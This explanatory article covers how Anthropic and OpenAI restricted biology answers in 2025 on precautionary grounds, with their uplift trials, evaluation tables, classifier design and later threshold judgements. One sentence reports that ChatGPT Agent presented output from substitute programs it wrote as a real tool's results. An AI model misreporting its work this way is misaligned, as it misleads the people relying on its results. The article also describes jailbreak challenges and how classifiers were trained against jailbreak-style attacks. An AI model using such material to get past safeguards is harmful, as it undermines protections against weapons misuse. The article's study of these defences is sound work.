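# Tighter Limits on Biology Answers After the Precautionary AI Risk Decisions of 2025

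## What background does a reader need on AI safeguards and dual-use biology?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, can answer questions about biology from school homework up to laboratory research. A small part of that knowledge could also help someone build a biological weapon. In 2025 two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, tightened what their most capable models would tell the public about biology. They did it in three launches over eleven weeks:

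- 22 May 2025: Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections against misuse and theft that it had not activated for any earlier model.
- 17 July 2025: OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and run code on a user's behalf, and treated it as having "High" capability in biology.
- 7 August 2025: OpenAI released GPT-5 and treated its reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, the same way.

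A separate filter now cut off Claude Opus 4's answers on a narrow range of weapons-related biology. Users of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 who asked for laboratory detail in fields such as virology got a general explanation or no answer, and those whose requests looked like weapons work risked losing their accounts.

Neither company had shown that its model was dangerous. Anthropic wrote at launch that it had "not yet determined" whether Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3. OpenAI conceded that it lacked "definitive evidence" in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a published report on the model's abilities, risks and safeguards. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) contains nearly the same sentence. All three launches therefore rested on a precautionary determination, which is a decision to apply the safeguards for a dangerous level of ability because the company could not rule that level out.

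### Dual-use biology

Dual-use biology is biological knowledge or work that can be used for medicine or research and also to make a weapon. For example, scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. Scientists also developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Both examples come from Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), which explains the filters on a later model.

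A question about method reads the same to an AI company whoever sends it. A vaccine developer and a would-be attacker might both ask why a culture is growing poorly. Anthropic warned that capable attackers know this and can make a dangerous task look like ordinary research. The overlap between legitimate and dangerous work extends across broad areas of biology. OpenAI's June 2025 policy statement, *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, lists virology experiments, immunology and genetic engineering among its dual-use subjects. Any limit on answers in fields that broad will probably let some risky help through and also deny some honest researchers an answer.

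### Uplift, novices and long projects

Uplift is the help a model gives someone beyond what they could do with other available tools. The same answer can provide a lot of uplift or none, depending on what else the person can use. A model that explains how vaccines work gives a reader almost no uplift, since any library has a textbook with the same explanation. A model that reads a student's notes on a failed experiment and works out what went wrong may give a good deal, because most people have no experienced colleague to ask instead.

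Both companies compare their models with a fixed baseline from the past. Anthropic uses the online resources of 2023, and OpenAI uses the tools of 2021. If a company instead compared each new model only with the chatbots already on sale, every release might add a little and none would ever look like a large step. Anthropic acknowledged in its policy that the comparison is hard to make.

The companies worry about novices mainly because there are so many of them. Few people have the training to make a biological weapon unaided. A model that could stand in for that training would enlarge the group enormously, and Anthropic saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve by as much. Anthropic's example of a novice is someone with an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. The companies also worry that experts might use a model to make something worse than what already exists, and both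 set separate, higher thresholds for that kind of help. While OpenAI was preparing ChatGPT Agent, its outside advisers pointed to an intermediate case, in which experts might use a model to produce or modify known threats. OpenAI built safeguards for that as well, although its definition of High capability covers only novices.

Companies also distinguish between providing a single fact and guiding someone for weeks. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the biosecurity specialists the company consulted described weapons work as skill-intensive, prone to failure and full of bottlenecks. A model would contribute mostly through many exchanges over a long period. OpenAI reached a similar view and put the time at weeks or months. Anthropic therefore did not design its new protections to block requests for single, commonly available facts, such as the chemical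 formula of a known nerve agent, though they often do block them.

For the same reason, both companies focus on universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that defeat a model's safeguards across most questions in a field. Someone who needs hundreds of forbidden answers gains little from a method that extracts only one.

### The two company frameworks in mid-2025

Each company had set out in advance, in a voluntary policy, what it would do if a model became dangerous. These policies center on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, set by the company, that trigger stronger safeguards.

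Anthropic first published its framework in September 2023. The version in force when Claude Opus 4 came out, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), had taken effect eight days earlier. It sorts protections into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-2 as the baseline. ASL-3 adds deployment measures, which must withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and security measures against the theft of the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work. ASL-3 includes security because a thief with the weights could run the model without the company's filters.

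The threshold that leads to ASL-3 in this field is called CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses it if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" create or obtain such weapons and deploy them. An appendix to the same policy instead says "obtaining, producing, or deploying", which seems to mean that help with any one of those steps would be enough. The imagined attacker in the appendix has funding and up to a year to spend but starts with no specialised expertise.

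The policy gives no figure for how much help counts as "significant." Anthropic admitted that it was unsure how to choose a specific threshold, and it keeps a confidential list of particular abilities that would concern it.

The May decision was possible because the policy put the burden of proof on Anthropic. To keep a model at ASL-2, the company had to make a positive case that the model was far enough below the threshold, covering the likely routes to harm, test results, and a forecast of how much further training might add. The tests had to use "helpful-only" versions of the model, which lack the usual safety training, because testers learn little about a model's knowledge when it refuses to answer. If the case fell short, Anthropic had to treat the model as though it had crossed the threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision, then had to share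 it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy.

OpenAI's equivalent is its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025. It addresses "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model has High capability in biology and chemistry if it "can provide meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices that enables them to create "known biological or chemical threats". A novice is "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", and "counterfactual" assistance means uplift beyond what that person could have managed with the tools of 2021. The next level, Critical, covers models that could, for instance, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

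At OpenAI, an internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends whether to treat a threshold as crossed. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may do so without the group. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision. Under the framework, the group makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence and can request deeper research before making a recommendation. This standard is looser than Anthropic's rule about unproven cases, but in the summer of 2025 it led to the same result. Neither framework gave anyone outside the company a vote.

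The thresholds described here governed the 2025 decisions. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, introducing version 3.0 in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026).

### Four ways to narrow an answer

A company that wants a model to give away less biology has four main tools, and a user experiences each of them differently.

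In a trained refusal, the model itself declines all or part of a request because its training rewarded it for declining similar ones. This works well enough for openly malicious requests. OpenAI explained that it works badly for dual-use questions because a model that can only help fully or refuse has to guess the user's intent, which an attacker can hide.

A model can avoid guessing a user's intent by giving a less detailed answer that explains the principle and leaves out the steps. Someone who asks about growing a virus for a vaccine might learn which kinds of conditions matter but get no protocol and no help with a failed attempt. OpenAI made this its default for the general public in June 2025 because it considered step-by-step instructions and laboratory troubleshooting the risky part. It trains for this with a method called safe-completion, which teaches the model to give as much help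 as policy allows. For dual-use questions, that often means a general answer. One drawback is that users may not notice that anything is missing.

A safety classifier is an AI system, separate from the main model, that reads requests or answers and blocks those it judges to be in a restricted category. Because it is separate, an attacker who gets the model to act against its training still has to get past the classifier. A milder variant, the fallback, sends a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Anthropic's 2025 policy listed fallbacks as a possible stopgap, and the company relied on them heavily for Claude Fable 5 a year later.

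An account ban targets the user rather than a single answer. Automated systems and human reviewers check conversations for signs of misuse, and the company can then ban the user or, in extreme cases, notify the police. This takes longer than blocking an answer, but it can still work if a weapons project requires weeks of questions.

Trusted access gives vetted users, such as an established vaccine laboratory, fewer restrictions than the public. Both companies had provided for it in their frameworks by the time of these launches.

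### Counting a filter's mistakes

Every filter makes two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless request that the filter blocks, and a false negative is a request that it should have blocked but did not. Two figures summarise these errors: precision, the share of flagged items that the filter was right to flag, and recall, the share of items it should have flagged that it did flag.

Suppose users send 1,000 biology questions, 20 of which belong to the restricted category. A filter flags 40 questions, including 16 of those 20. Its recall is 16 out of 20, or 80%, and its precision is 16 out of 40, or 40%. The other 24 flagged questions are false positives. They are only about 2.4% of the 980 harmless questions but most of what the filter blocks. This happens whenever the filter's target is rare, and weapons-related questions are presumably much rarer than 20 in 1,000.

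If the company makes the filter more sensitive, so that it flags 100 questions and catches 19 of the 20, recall rises to 95% but precision drops to 19%. Now 81 people with harmless questions lose their answer, up from 24. A better filter can improve both figures, but with a given filter the company has to trade one against the other. OpenAI chose recall for ChatGPT Agent and stated that its safeguards would sometimes block safe uses. Anthropic aimed at a much narrower range of content but still called false positives inevitable.

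### Before May 2025

Until these launches, the main protection was training models to refuse dangerous requests. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had classified all its earlier models under ASL-2. For dangerous biology requests, this standard relied mainly on that training, along with a usage policy and some automated detection of misuse. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its previous leading model, with these safeguards. OpenAI also described refusal as its historical approach.

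OpenAI introduced its biology safeguards gradually. In April 2025 it released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, with a monitor that looked for prompts about biological and chemical threats (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI adds threat filter to its smartest models*). OpenAI had found both models to be below the High threshold, so its own framework did not yet require the safeguards for that level. By June the company was running early versions of its whole plan, including blocked responses and account enforcement, on o3 and many of its other current models. It used these early versions to improve the filters and fix problems in its human review.

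## Why did Anthropic and OpenAI act without proof that their models were dangerous?

Both companies judged that waiting for proof could cost far more than acting without it. Neither set out the whole argument in one place, but their documents from 2025 contain four premises that fit together:

- An attack with a biological weapon could do catastrophic harm.
- Tests cannot settle before a release whether a model would help someone carry out such an attack.
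- Models improve in small steps, so the release that crosses the threshold may look much like the one before it.
- A company can remove safeguards later if it finds that they were unnecessary.

A company that accepts all four should add the safeguards first and finish testing afterwards. Anthropic relied mainly on the limits of its tests. OpenAI relied on the small steps when it launched ChatGPT Agent. Three weeks later, its main reason for GPT-5's safeguards was instead to be ready for future versions.

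### How far the severity of the harm goes

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives the company's fullest case for singling out biology. A virus could spread far beyond an attacker's first targets, whereas most weapons have local effects. Cheaper DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits have also lowered the material barriers to an attack. Lack of know-how is another barrier, and a chatbot could lower it in a way that a website cannot, because it can respond when someone gets stuck. On the day Claude Opus 4 came out, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that the newest models might be able to help would-be terrorists engineer a pandemic (Perrigo, 2025).

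Anthropic still classed the scenario as low probability and high impact. It added that its staff disagree about how large the risk is and whether anyone can estimate it meaningfully.

The severity of the possible harm is the easiest premise to accept, but it does little to explain the companies' decisions. If the harm is large enough, even a tiny chance of it justifies a safeguard that restricts little legitimate use. That reasoning would have justified ASL-3 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet too, which Anthropic released without it. The argument also depends on the safeguard being narrow. Anthropic's filter in 2025 covered a narrow range of weapons-related content, while OpenAI's limits also covered ordinary virology, so OpenAI needed a stronger case.

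### What Anthropic's tests could not rule out

Anthropic decided on the stronger protections before it had determined whether Claude Opus 4 needed them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had shown some improvement on tasks that stand in for weapons work, and after its release the company resolved to protect its next leading model even if it had not established a need. Anthropic explained in its ASL-3 report that it wanted the protections in place before they became mandatory and expected to need time to improve them. The later tests of Claude Opus 4 gave the company no reason to reverse the decision.

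Most of Anthropic's tests could show that a model lacked a dangerous ability, but not that it had one. The system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 distinguishes these "rule-out" tests from "rule-in" tests. A model that does badly on a rule-out test almost certainly lacks the ability, while doing well removes a reason to call the model safe but doesn't prove it is dangerous. Rule-in tests, which aim to show that a model has crossed the threshold, are much harder to run, typically because they need human participants, and Anthropic gave priority to rule-out tests.

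Anthropic did run one substantial trial with people. Groups of 8 to 10 contractors had up to two days to write a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric. The internet-only group averaged 25% (±13 points), compared with 42% (±11) for the group using Claude Sonnet 4 and 63% (±13) for the group using Claude Opus 4.

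Anthropic measured uplift by dividing the assisted score by the unassisted one, and got 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4. It had judged that an uplift of 5 times or more would add significant risk and that 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable. Claude Opus 4 was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic decided that its result was too close to 2.8 to rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

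That caution is reasonable because the uplift ratio depends heavily on the unassisted score, which came from a handful of people. A score of 63% would mean an uplift of more than 5 times if the true unassisted average were 12%, the bottom of its range, but about 1.7 times if it were 38%. However, every participant's plan contained critical failures, so probably none would have worked as written.

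Anthropic's other tests for this threshold pointed in different directions:

| Test | Anthropic's line | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with people | 2.8 times or less acceptable; 5 times or more significant added risk | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
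| Weapons knowledge questions | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Laboratory skills, four parts | Human level on all four | Three of four | Close on three |

The long virology tasks caused the most concern. On one of them, Claude Opus 4's best score in five attempts passed the threshold for ruling in a dangerous capability. But both new models did slightly worse on the weapons knowledge questions than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had beaten the experts on 18 of 33. Anthropic considered the human marking of these questions unreliable. The questions with images were no longer useful for assessing risk because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already outscored the experts on them.

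Deloitte's biosecurity staff also spent three days questioning the models as an attacker might, in a test with no numerical threshold. They reported that Claude Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the path to a weapon, and that Claude Sonnet 4 had improved too little to matter. Both models still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. According to the ASL-3 report, some outside testers told Anthropic that Claude Opus 4 was different in kind from anything they had tested.

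Anthropic did not treat every improvement as a reason for precaution, and it kept Claude Sonnet 4 at ASL-2. The model's uplift was only a little above the 1.53 times that Anthropic calculated for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. However, Claude Sonnet 4 scored above 50% on both virology tasks, so neither result ruled out dangerous capability. The planning trial also used an early version of the model that was probably weaker than the released one. Anthropic planned more testing but did not expect it to change the outcome. Anthropic judged each model on the evidence as a whole, and it reached different conclusions because Claude Opus 4 was clearly stronger on the tests that worried the company most.

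More time would have allowed a larger trial, and one with a hundred people in each group would have narrowed the estimated range of uplift. But it would not have shown whether someone with a better plan could carry it out in a laboratory, and Anthropic admitted that it did not know how uplift in a trial translates into uplift in the world.

Anthropic had run a small laboratory study in 2024, in which eight participants followed basic protocols. Those with access to Claude did no better than those with only the internet, but everyone did surprisingly well. Anthropic took this as a hint that hands-on skill may be less of an obstacle than many people think. The result could equally mean that the model added nothing, and eight people are too few to support either reading. A much larger laboratory trial with 153 novices, published by Hong and colleagues in February 2026, found no significant effect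 of mid-2025 models on performance in its core tasks. Nobody had that result in May 2025, and no company could have produced it in the weeks before a launch.

### ChatGPT Agent and the small steps

OpenAI had less direct evidence than Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), a July 2025 comparison of seven AI companies, lists Anthropic as the only one with a trial of this kind. OpenAI's quiz study with novices used the product with its safeguards on, so it could not show what the model could do without them.

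For its capability tests, OpenAI mostly compared a helpful-only version of ChatGPT Agent with human experts and with its earlier models. The results were uneven:

- On 350 virology troubleshooting questions, ChatGPT Agent did no better than earlier models. Every model in the comparison beat the human average of 40%, including the much older GPT-4o.
- OpenAI adapted 108 questions from a public set called ProtocolQA, each of which plants an error in a published laboratory protocol and asks how to fix it. ChatGPT Agent did better than any earlier OpenAI model but fell short of 42%, the median score of 19 scientists with PhDs and laboratory experience.
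- Another set covered tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists seldom write down. All the models beat the 63% of an expert at the 80th percentile, and none reached the experts' consensus score of 80%.
- Specialists from Signature Science, a national security contractor, tried to get help with designing new threats. They found that the model summarised published work well but added nothing significant to existing resources.

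These comparisons do not show that ChatGPT Agent was safe, because a model that falls short of a PhD scientist could still help a novice a lot. They also do not show a leap in ability, since GPT-4o would have been classified as High too if beating the average expert at virology troubleshooting were enough.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tested ChatGPT Agent for OpenAI, found the clearest gains. Eight of its staff judged the model about as good as the older o3 on most tasks and better at those that required finding and combining many sources. On ten very hard questions that depend on searching the scientific literature, ChatGPT Agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 correct answers over ten runs. The test was very small, and it probably exaggerates the gap because SecureBio deliberately chose questions that o3 usually got wrong.

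ChatGPT Agent performed less well in other parts of SecureBio's work. It failed the virology questions that o3 usually failed. It also scored below o3 on two further tests, after the product apparently changed during testing and began to answer after only a few seconds of thought. When it could not install a biological design tool, it wrote substitute programs and presented their output as the tool's results. Two virologists who spent about ten hours with the model were more concerned. They found that it could handle background, experimental design and practical advice in a single request, and was better than earlier models at locating obscure publications.

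OpenAI also asked seven biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with the helpful-only version. They rated its average success at about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10. They found it about as good as a specialist on questions about protocols and troubleshooting, but it was less reliable when it had to use software or carry out a series of actions.

The experts thought that graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields would benefit most, because they already have laboratory experience and judgement. An undergraduate would still need practical skills, and the model's mistakes could set back even someone with some experience by months. The experts worried most about a resourceful novice who kept going. These findings fit OpenAI's definition of High capability rather poorly, because the definition concerns novices and the strongest evidence of uplift was for people with more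 training.

OpenAI based the classification on cumulative gains. Its previous models were already "on the cusp" of High capability, and ChatGPT Agent was somewhat better. OpenAI reasoned that recent gains might each look minor but together could push a model over the threshold. It also treated its test scores as a lower bound on what the model could do, because better prompting or further training might bring out abilities the testers had missed.

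Like OpenAI's fixed baseline of 2021, this guards against the danger that no single release looks like a large step. But the reasoning does not identify a stopping point. OpenAI could have made the same case for o3 in April, when it found that model below the threshold. The decision to act in July was a judgement about how much margin to leave, and none of the published scores required it.

### GPT-5 and the case for getting ready

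By August the argument from small steps had become harder to use, because GPT-5 was barely better at biology than its predecessor. SecureBio ran its question sets ten times on each model and obtained these averages:

| SecureBio test | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 41.4% | 42.0% | 22.6% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 53.7% | 58.3% | 30.8% |
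| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.0% | 49.2% | 32.4% |
| World Class Biology | 47.6% | 44.1% | No figure |

The helpful-only versions were just as close. On a long virology task, gpt-5-thinking scored 0.825 and o3 scored 0.830.

OpenAI added one new test, TroubleshootingBench. It asked scientists with PhDs to write down protocols they had personally used, change several steps in any that came from a publication, and invent realistic mistakes. The test has 52 protocols with three questions each. Because the procedures are not available online, a model cannot look up or remember the answers. Twelve other PhD experts took the test, and OpenAI used their 80th-percentile score of 36.4% as a guide to what counts as a strong result. The new model scored highest of the models tested, one percentage point ahead of o3. On the older tests, o3 still led in tacit knowledge and ChatGPT Agent led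 on ProtocolQA.

OpenAI's main stated reason for the High classification was "organizational readiness" for future, possibly more capable updates to gpt-5-thinking. It described the model as still on the cusp of High capability. Anthropic had given a similar reason in May, writing that it wanted to start improving its protections early.

A company may tighten its safeguards to be ready for later models, even if the current model is not dangerous. Engineers need real traffic to find a filter's faults, and a company would rather find them before the filter is needed, but users lose answers in the meantime. Wanting to be ready is also a weak justification because a company could give it at any time, for any model. It helped OpenAI's case that early versions of its safeguards were already running on o3, so extending them to the next model was a fairly small step.

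OpenAI's decision applied to only some of the GPT-5 models. OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking as High, including gpt-5-thinking-pro, a setting that uses more computing power on each answer. The automated filters covered all traffic to those two and to the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini. OpenAI did not list gpt-5-main, the fast model that answers most ChatGPT questions, among the models covered.

### What outside critics could check

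Three weeks after the launch of Claude Opus 4, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published the most detailed criticism at the time. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (Ho and Berg, 2025) examined what eight AI companies had published about their biology tests.

One complaint was that Anthropic's thresholds were hard to interpret. The planning trial put the unassisted score at 25%, so an uplift of 5 times would require a score of 125%. That is possible only if scores can exceed 100%, and the system card did not give the range. Anthropic's alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, may have the same problem. If it means a gain of 80 percentage points, a group starting from 25% would have to reach 105%. Anthropic did not publish the marking rubric or explain how it arrived at 2.8 and 5.

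Anthropic wrote in the system card that it withheld some thresholds and results because they are sensitive, and that it shares the full assessment with its outside testing partners. In its ASL-3 report, it added that describing its threat models closely might encourage people to attempt misuse. OpenAI likewise kept some details of its safeguards out of the GPT-5 system card because attackers might use them. Ho and Berg accepted part of this defence, but replied that publishing some of the omitted details, such as the range of possible scores, would help readers a good deal without helping attackers. Outsiders had to take the companies' word for most results.

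The companies also doubted that the tests measured the right things. Multiple-choice questions and written plans do not capture manual skill, and they barely test whether someone could get a laboratory and equipment without attracting attention. A high score is therefore hard to interpret, although a low one is reassuring. Anthropic had already called text-based trials "substantially weaker proxies" for real scenarios, but in September it argued that they nevertheless showed that a model could plausibly help a non-expert more than the internet could. A similar experiment in 2023 had found no significant difference. Anthropic was also helping to pay for a larger laboratory study.

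Another weakness was that each company mostly tested its own models with its own methods, so whether a model counted as potentially dangerous depended partly on how thoroughly its developer had tested it. Ho and Berg pointed out that nobody knew how OpenAI's o4-mini would do in Anthropic's planning trial, although they considered it broadly as capable as Claude Opus 4. They found no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested for biological risk. SecureBio later tested xAI's Grok 4 alongside GPT-5 and found the two roughly comparable on most of the question sets.

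Despite their criticism, Ho and Berg concluded that Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating ASL-3. The tests made it plausible that a chatbot could enable an amateur to build a weapon, though they gave no strong evidence of it. Anthropic's policy required it to show that the threshold was some distance away, which it could not do with such tests.

That conclusion seems right for May 2025. But under a rule that requires proof of safety, weak tests always lead to restriction, so a company whose tests never improve could keep restricting answers indefinitely without learning whether it needed to. How well the precautionary argument holds up over time depends on whether the companies replaced their early guesses with better evidence and were willing to lift the safeguards if that evidence was reassuring.

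### What became of the decisions

At launch, Anthropic wrote that it might return Claude Opus 4 to ASL-2 if the ordinary protections turned out to be enough. There is no sign that it ever did. In September 2025 it was still applying the ASL-3 filters to the Claude Opus 4 family, and it later released Claude Opus 4.6 under ASL-3 too. The evidence on OpenAI is thinner, but when it added a section on another subject to the GPT-5 system card in April 2026, it left the High classification in place.

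The companies could therefore remove the safeguards in principle, but neither is known to have done so. The promise may still have been sincere. Each new model was more capable than the last, and a company gains little by reassessing an old model while it is preparing a stronger one. Even so, users should not have expected a precautionary limit to be temporary.

Anthropic's policy of February 2026 also put less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The company now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1, which is close to the old CBRN-3 threshold, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development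 of new weapons.

Through 2026 Anthropic grew more confident that its best models had reached CB-1. The summary of the Mythos Preview card lists that threshold as probably crossed. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and its public version, Claude Fable 5, in June, it treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities. But according to *Behold Mythos!*, DeepLearning.AI's report on the launch, the company still found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use Mythos 5 to develop such weapons.

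On 7 August 2026, Anthropic wrote that its assessments showed that Fable 5 "could provide significant uplift" to a malicious actor, a much stronger statement than any of the three from 2025. But Anthropic did not say that this actor was a novice, and in the same post it discussed state weapons programmes. The following month, in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic explicitly discussed novices when it judged that the model had CB-1 capabilities.

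These later findings make the 2025 precautions look more sensible, because the ability Anthropic was preparing for arrived within about sixteen months. They do not show that Claude Opus 4 had it. Anthropic still distinguishes between models, and it judged, with some uncertainty, that the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 gives limited help to people who could not otherwise build such weapons.

The doubt is now about the higher threshold, CB-2. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 had not reached it, but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic had recently reworded the threshold. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old version concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the new one requires a model to replace world-leading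 specialists across the whole process. Anthropic called the change a clarification, but the new wording looks harder to meet, and a model that significantly helps well-resourced attackers might have qualified under the old one.

Anthropic also judged that Claude Opus 5 met the CB-1 threshold but not CB-2. It again decided, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 did not meet CB-2. Outside reviewers of the published evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably fell short, but they objected that the judgement relied on a few experts, perhaps fewer than ten, and that Anthropic had apparently not asked any third party to check it. They also suspected that one automated test had given the model too little computing time to show what it could do.

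Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) also puts that model at CB-1. In its most recent judgement, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, had not reached CB-2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the public version keeps its strong biology safeguards.

Part of the evidence came from an exercise in which teams worked with the model for up to 16 hours on demanding research problems, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. On the virus problem, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model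 often misjudged which ideas were new or important.

Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews each major system card, agreed with the decision but complained that Anthropic had not made clear how much higher the number would have had to be to change its answer. Ho and Berg had made a similar complaint about the uplift thresholds seventeen months earlier. Mowshowitz expects some model to eventually bring a step change, and he is not convinced that this way of testing would catch it in advance.

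## How did Claude Opus 4 and its 2025 successors filter biology requests?

Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4, like earlier Claude models, to refuse dangerous biology requests. It also added two new safety classifiers, which it calls Constitutional Classifiers. One checked each request, and the other checked the answer as the model wrote it.

Anthropic wanted a second layer because training alone did little against skilled testers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) compared how several versions of Claude handled a sample of prompts from a contest to break its safeguards. A version with no safety training gave a harmful answer to about 16% of the prompts, and the ordinary version to about 14%. A classifier on the requests cut this to 2%, and a second one on the answers cut it to 0.5%. The starting figure is low, probably because testers had often reworded the questions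 so heavily that even a full answer did little harm.

### From written rules to a working filter

The "constitution" in the name is a list of rules, in ordinary language, about what the model may and may not discuss. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post on the same research, gives a simple example: recipes for mustard are allowed and recipes for mustard gas are not. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic sorted uses of the model into three classes:

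- prohibited uses
- uses that could be permissible but are also relevant to the threats the company had in mind
- clearly permissible uses

Most of the difficulty in filtering dual-use biology comes from requests that are both legitimate and relevant to a weapon. Anthropic wrote that the classifiers learn to block harmful interactions related to its threat model and to allow permitted ones, which doesn't specify how they should treat these requests. The classifiers must have blocked at least some legitimate work, because Anthropic offered exemptions to vetted customers from the start.

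To turn the rules into training data, Anthropic's researchers had a helpful-only model write requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. They then made more examples by translating these, rewording them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also had a model invent new attacks. To teach the classifiers what to allow, they added many harmless requests, which they collected from outside contractors rather than from customers' conversations.

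This method adapts quickly because new rules can be turned into new examples, which are then used to train a new filter. Its weakness is that a classifier trained on invented questions may misjudge real ones. Anthropic's researchers later suggested that examples closer to real traffic could improve the classifiers.

The request classifier reads the whole prompt before the model starts to answer. With every token (a word or part of a word) of the answer, the answer classifier uses the text so far to estimate whether the complete answer will be harmful. If a score passes a set threshold, the system stops the answer at that point, but it cannot take back what the user has already read. Because a single high score can stop an answer, Sharma and colleagues trained the classifier to learn first from each token's score separately, and then increasingly from the highest score reached so far.

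Sharma and colleagues set the thresholds for the two classifiers by trying many combinations and keeping the one that caught the most attacks within fixed limits on wrongful refusals. One limit allowed these refusals to rise by no more than half a percentage point on longer exchanges from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

### Two requests on their way through

Suppose a student asks how a vaccine prepares the immune system. The request classifier gives the question a low score, and the model begins to answer. The answer classifier's scores stay low for every token, so the student receives the full answer without noticing the checks.

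Suppose a vaccine developer asks why a virus culture is producing so little virus. The request can fail at any of three points. The request classifier may block it because troubleshooting with a virus resembles some of the prohibited examples. If it passes, the model may decline because of its training. If the model answers, a general paragraph on cell health may go through, but more specific advice later may push the score over the threshold and cut the answer off.

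A blocked user saw an error message. Developers could explain the purpose of their work, as Anthropic's help pages later recommended, but the classifiers could not verify the explanation.

### What the filter was meant to catch

In its launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that the protections were aimed at "extended, end-to-end CBRN workflows", and only where the model would add to what people could already do without it. The classifiers at first covered only biological weapons, though Anthropic was considering extending them to some other CBRN weapons. The company expected false positives to affect "a narrow range of traffic".

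The classifiers were meant to stop long chains of questions, but they had to assess each answer as it came. They could interrupt a chain only by blocking individual steps, many of which would look like ordinary laboratory questions. This probably explains why the filter often blocked single facts that Anthropic had not set out to restrict.

### What the published tests measured

In a research paper from early 2025, Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers on rules about chemical weapons and used them to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model. The results therefore don't describe the filter on Claude Opus 4. The guarded model refused more than 95% of a large set of computer-generated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. The classifiers increased the computation required by 23.7%.

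The researchers also ran the classifiers on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. According to the blog post, the rise was not statistically significant, so the true figure could be noticeably higher or close to zero. Sharma and colleagues report that the rise was more noticeable on chemistry questions, as one would expect from a filter for chemical weapons.

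In February 2025, Anthropic also ran a week-long public challenge that invited anyone to extract answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a guarded model. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) states that 339 people got past the first question and four got past all eight. Those four took at least 33 hours each and 50 hours on average, and none finished before the sixth day. Anthropic judged that only one of the four had found a universal jailbreak and another was a borderline case.

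On seven of the eight questions, the winning answers also contained fewer of the expected details on average than answers from a model without safeguards. Part of this gap arose because, under the contest's rules, participants moved on as soon as an answer was good enough to pass.

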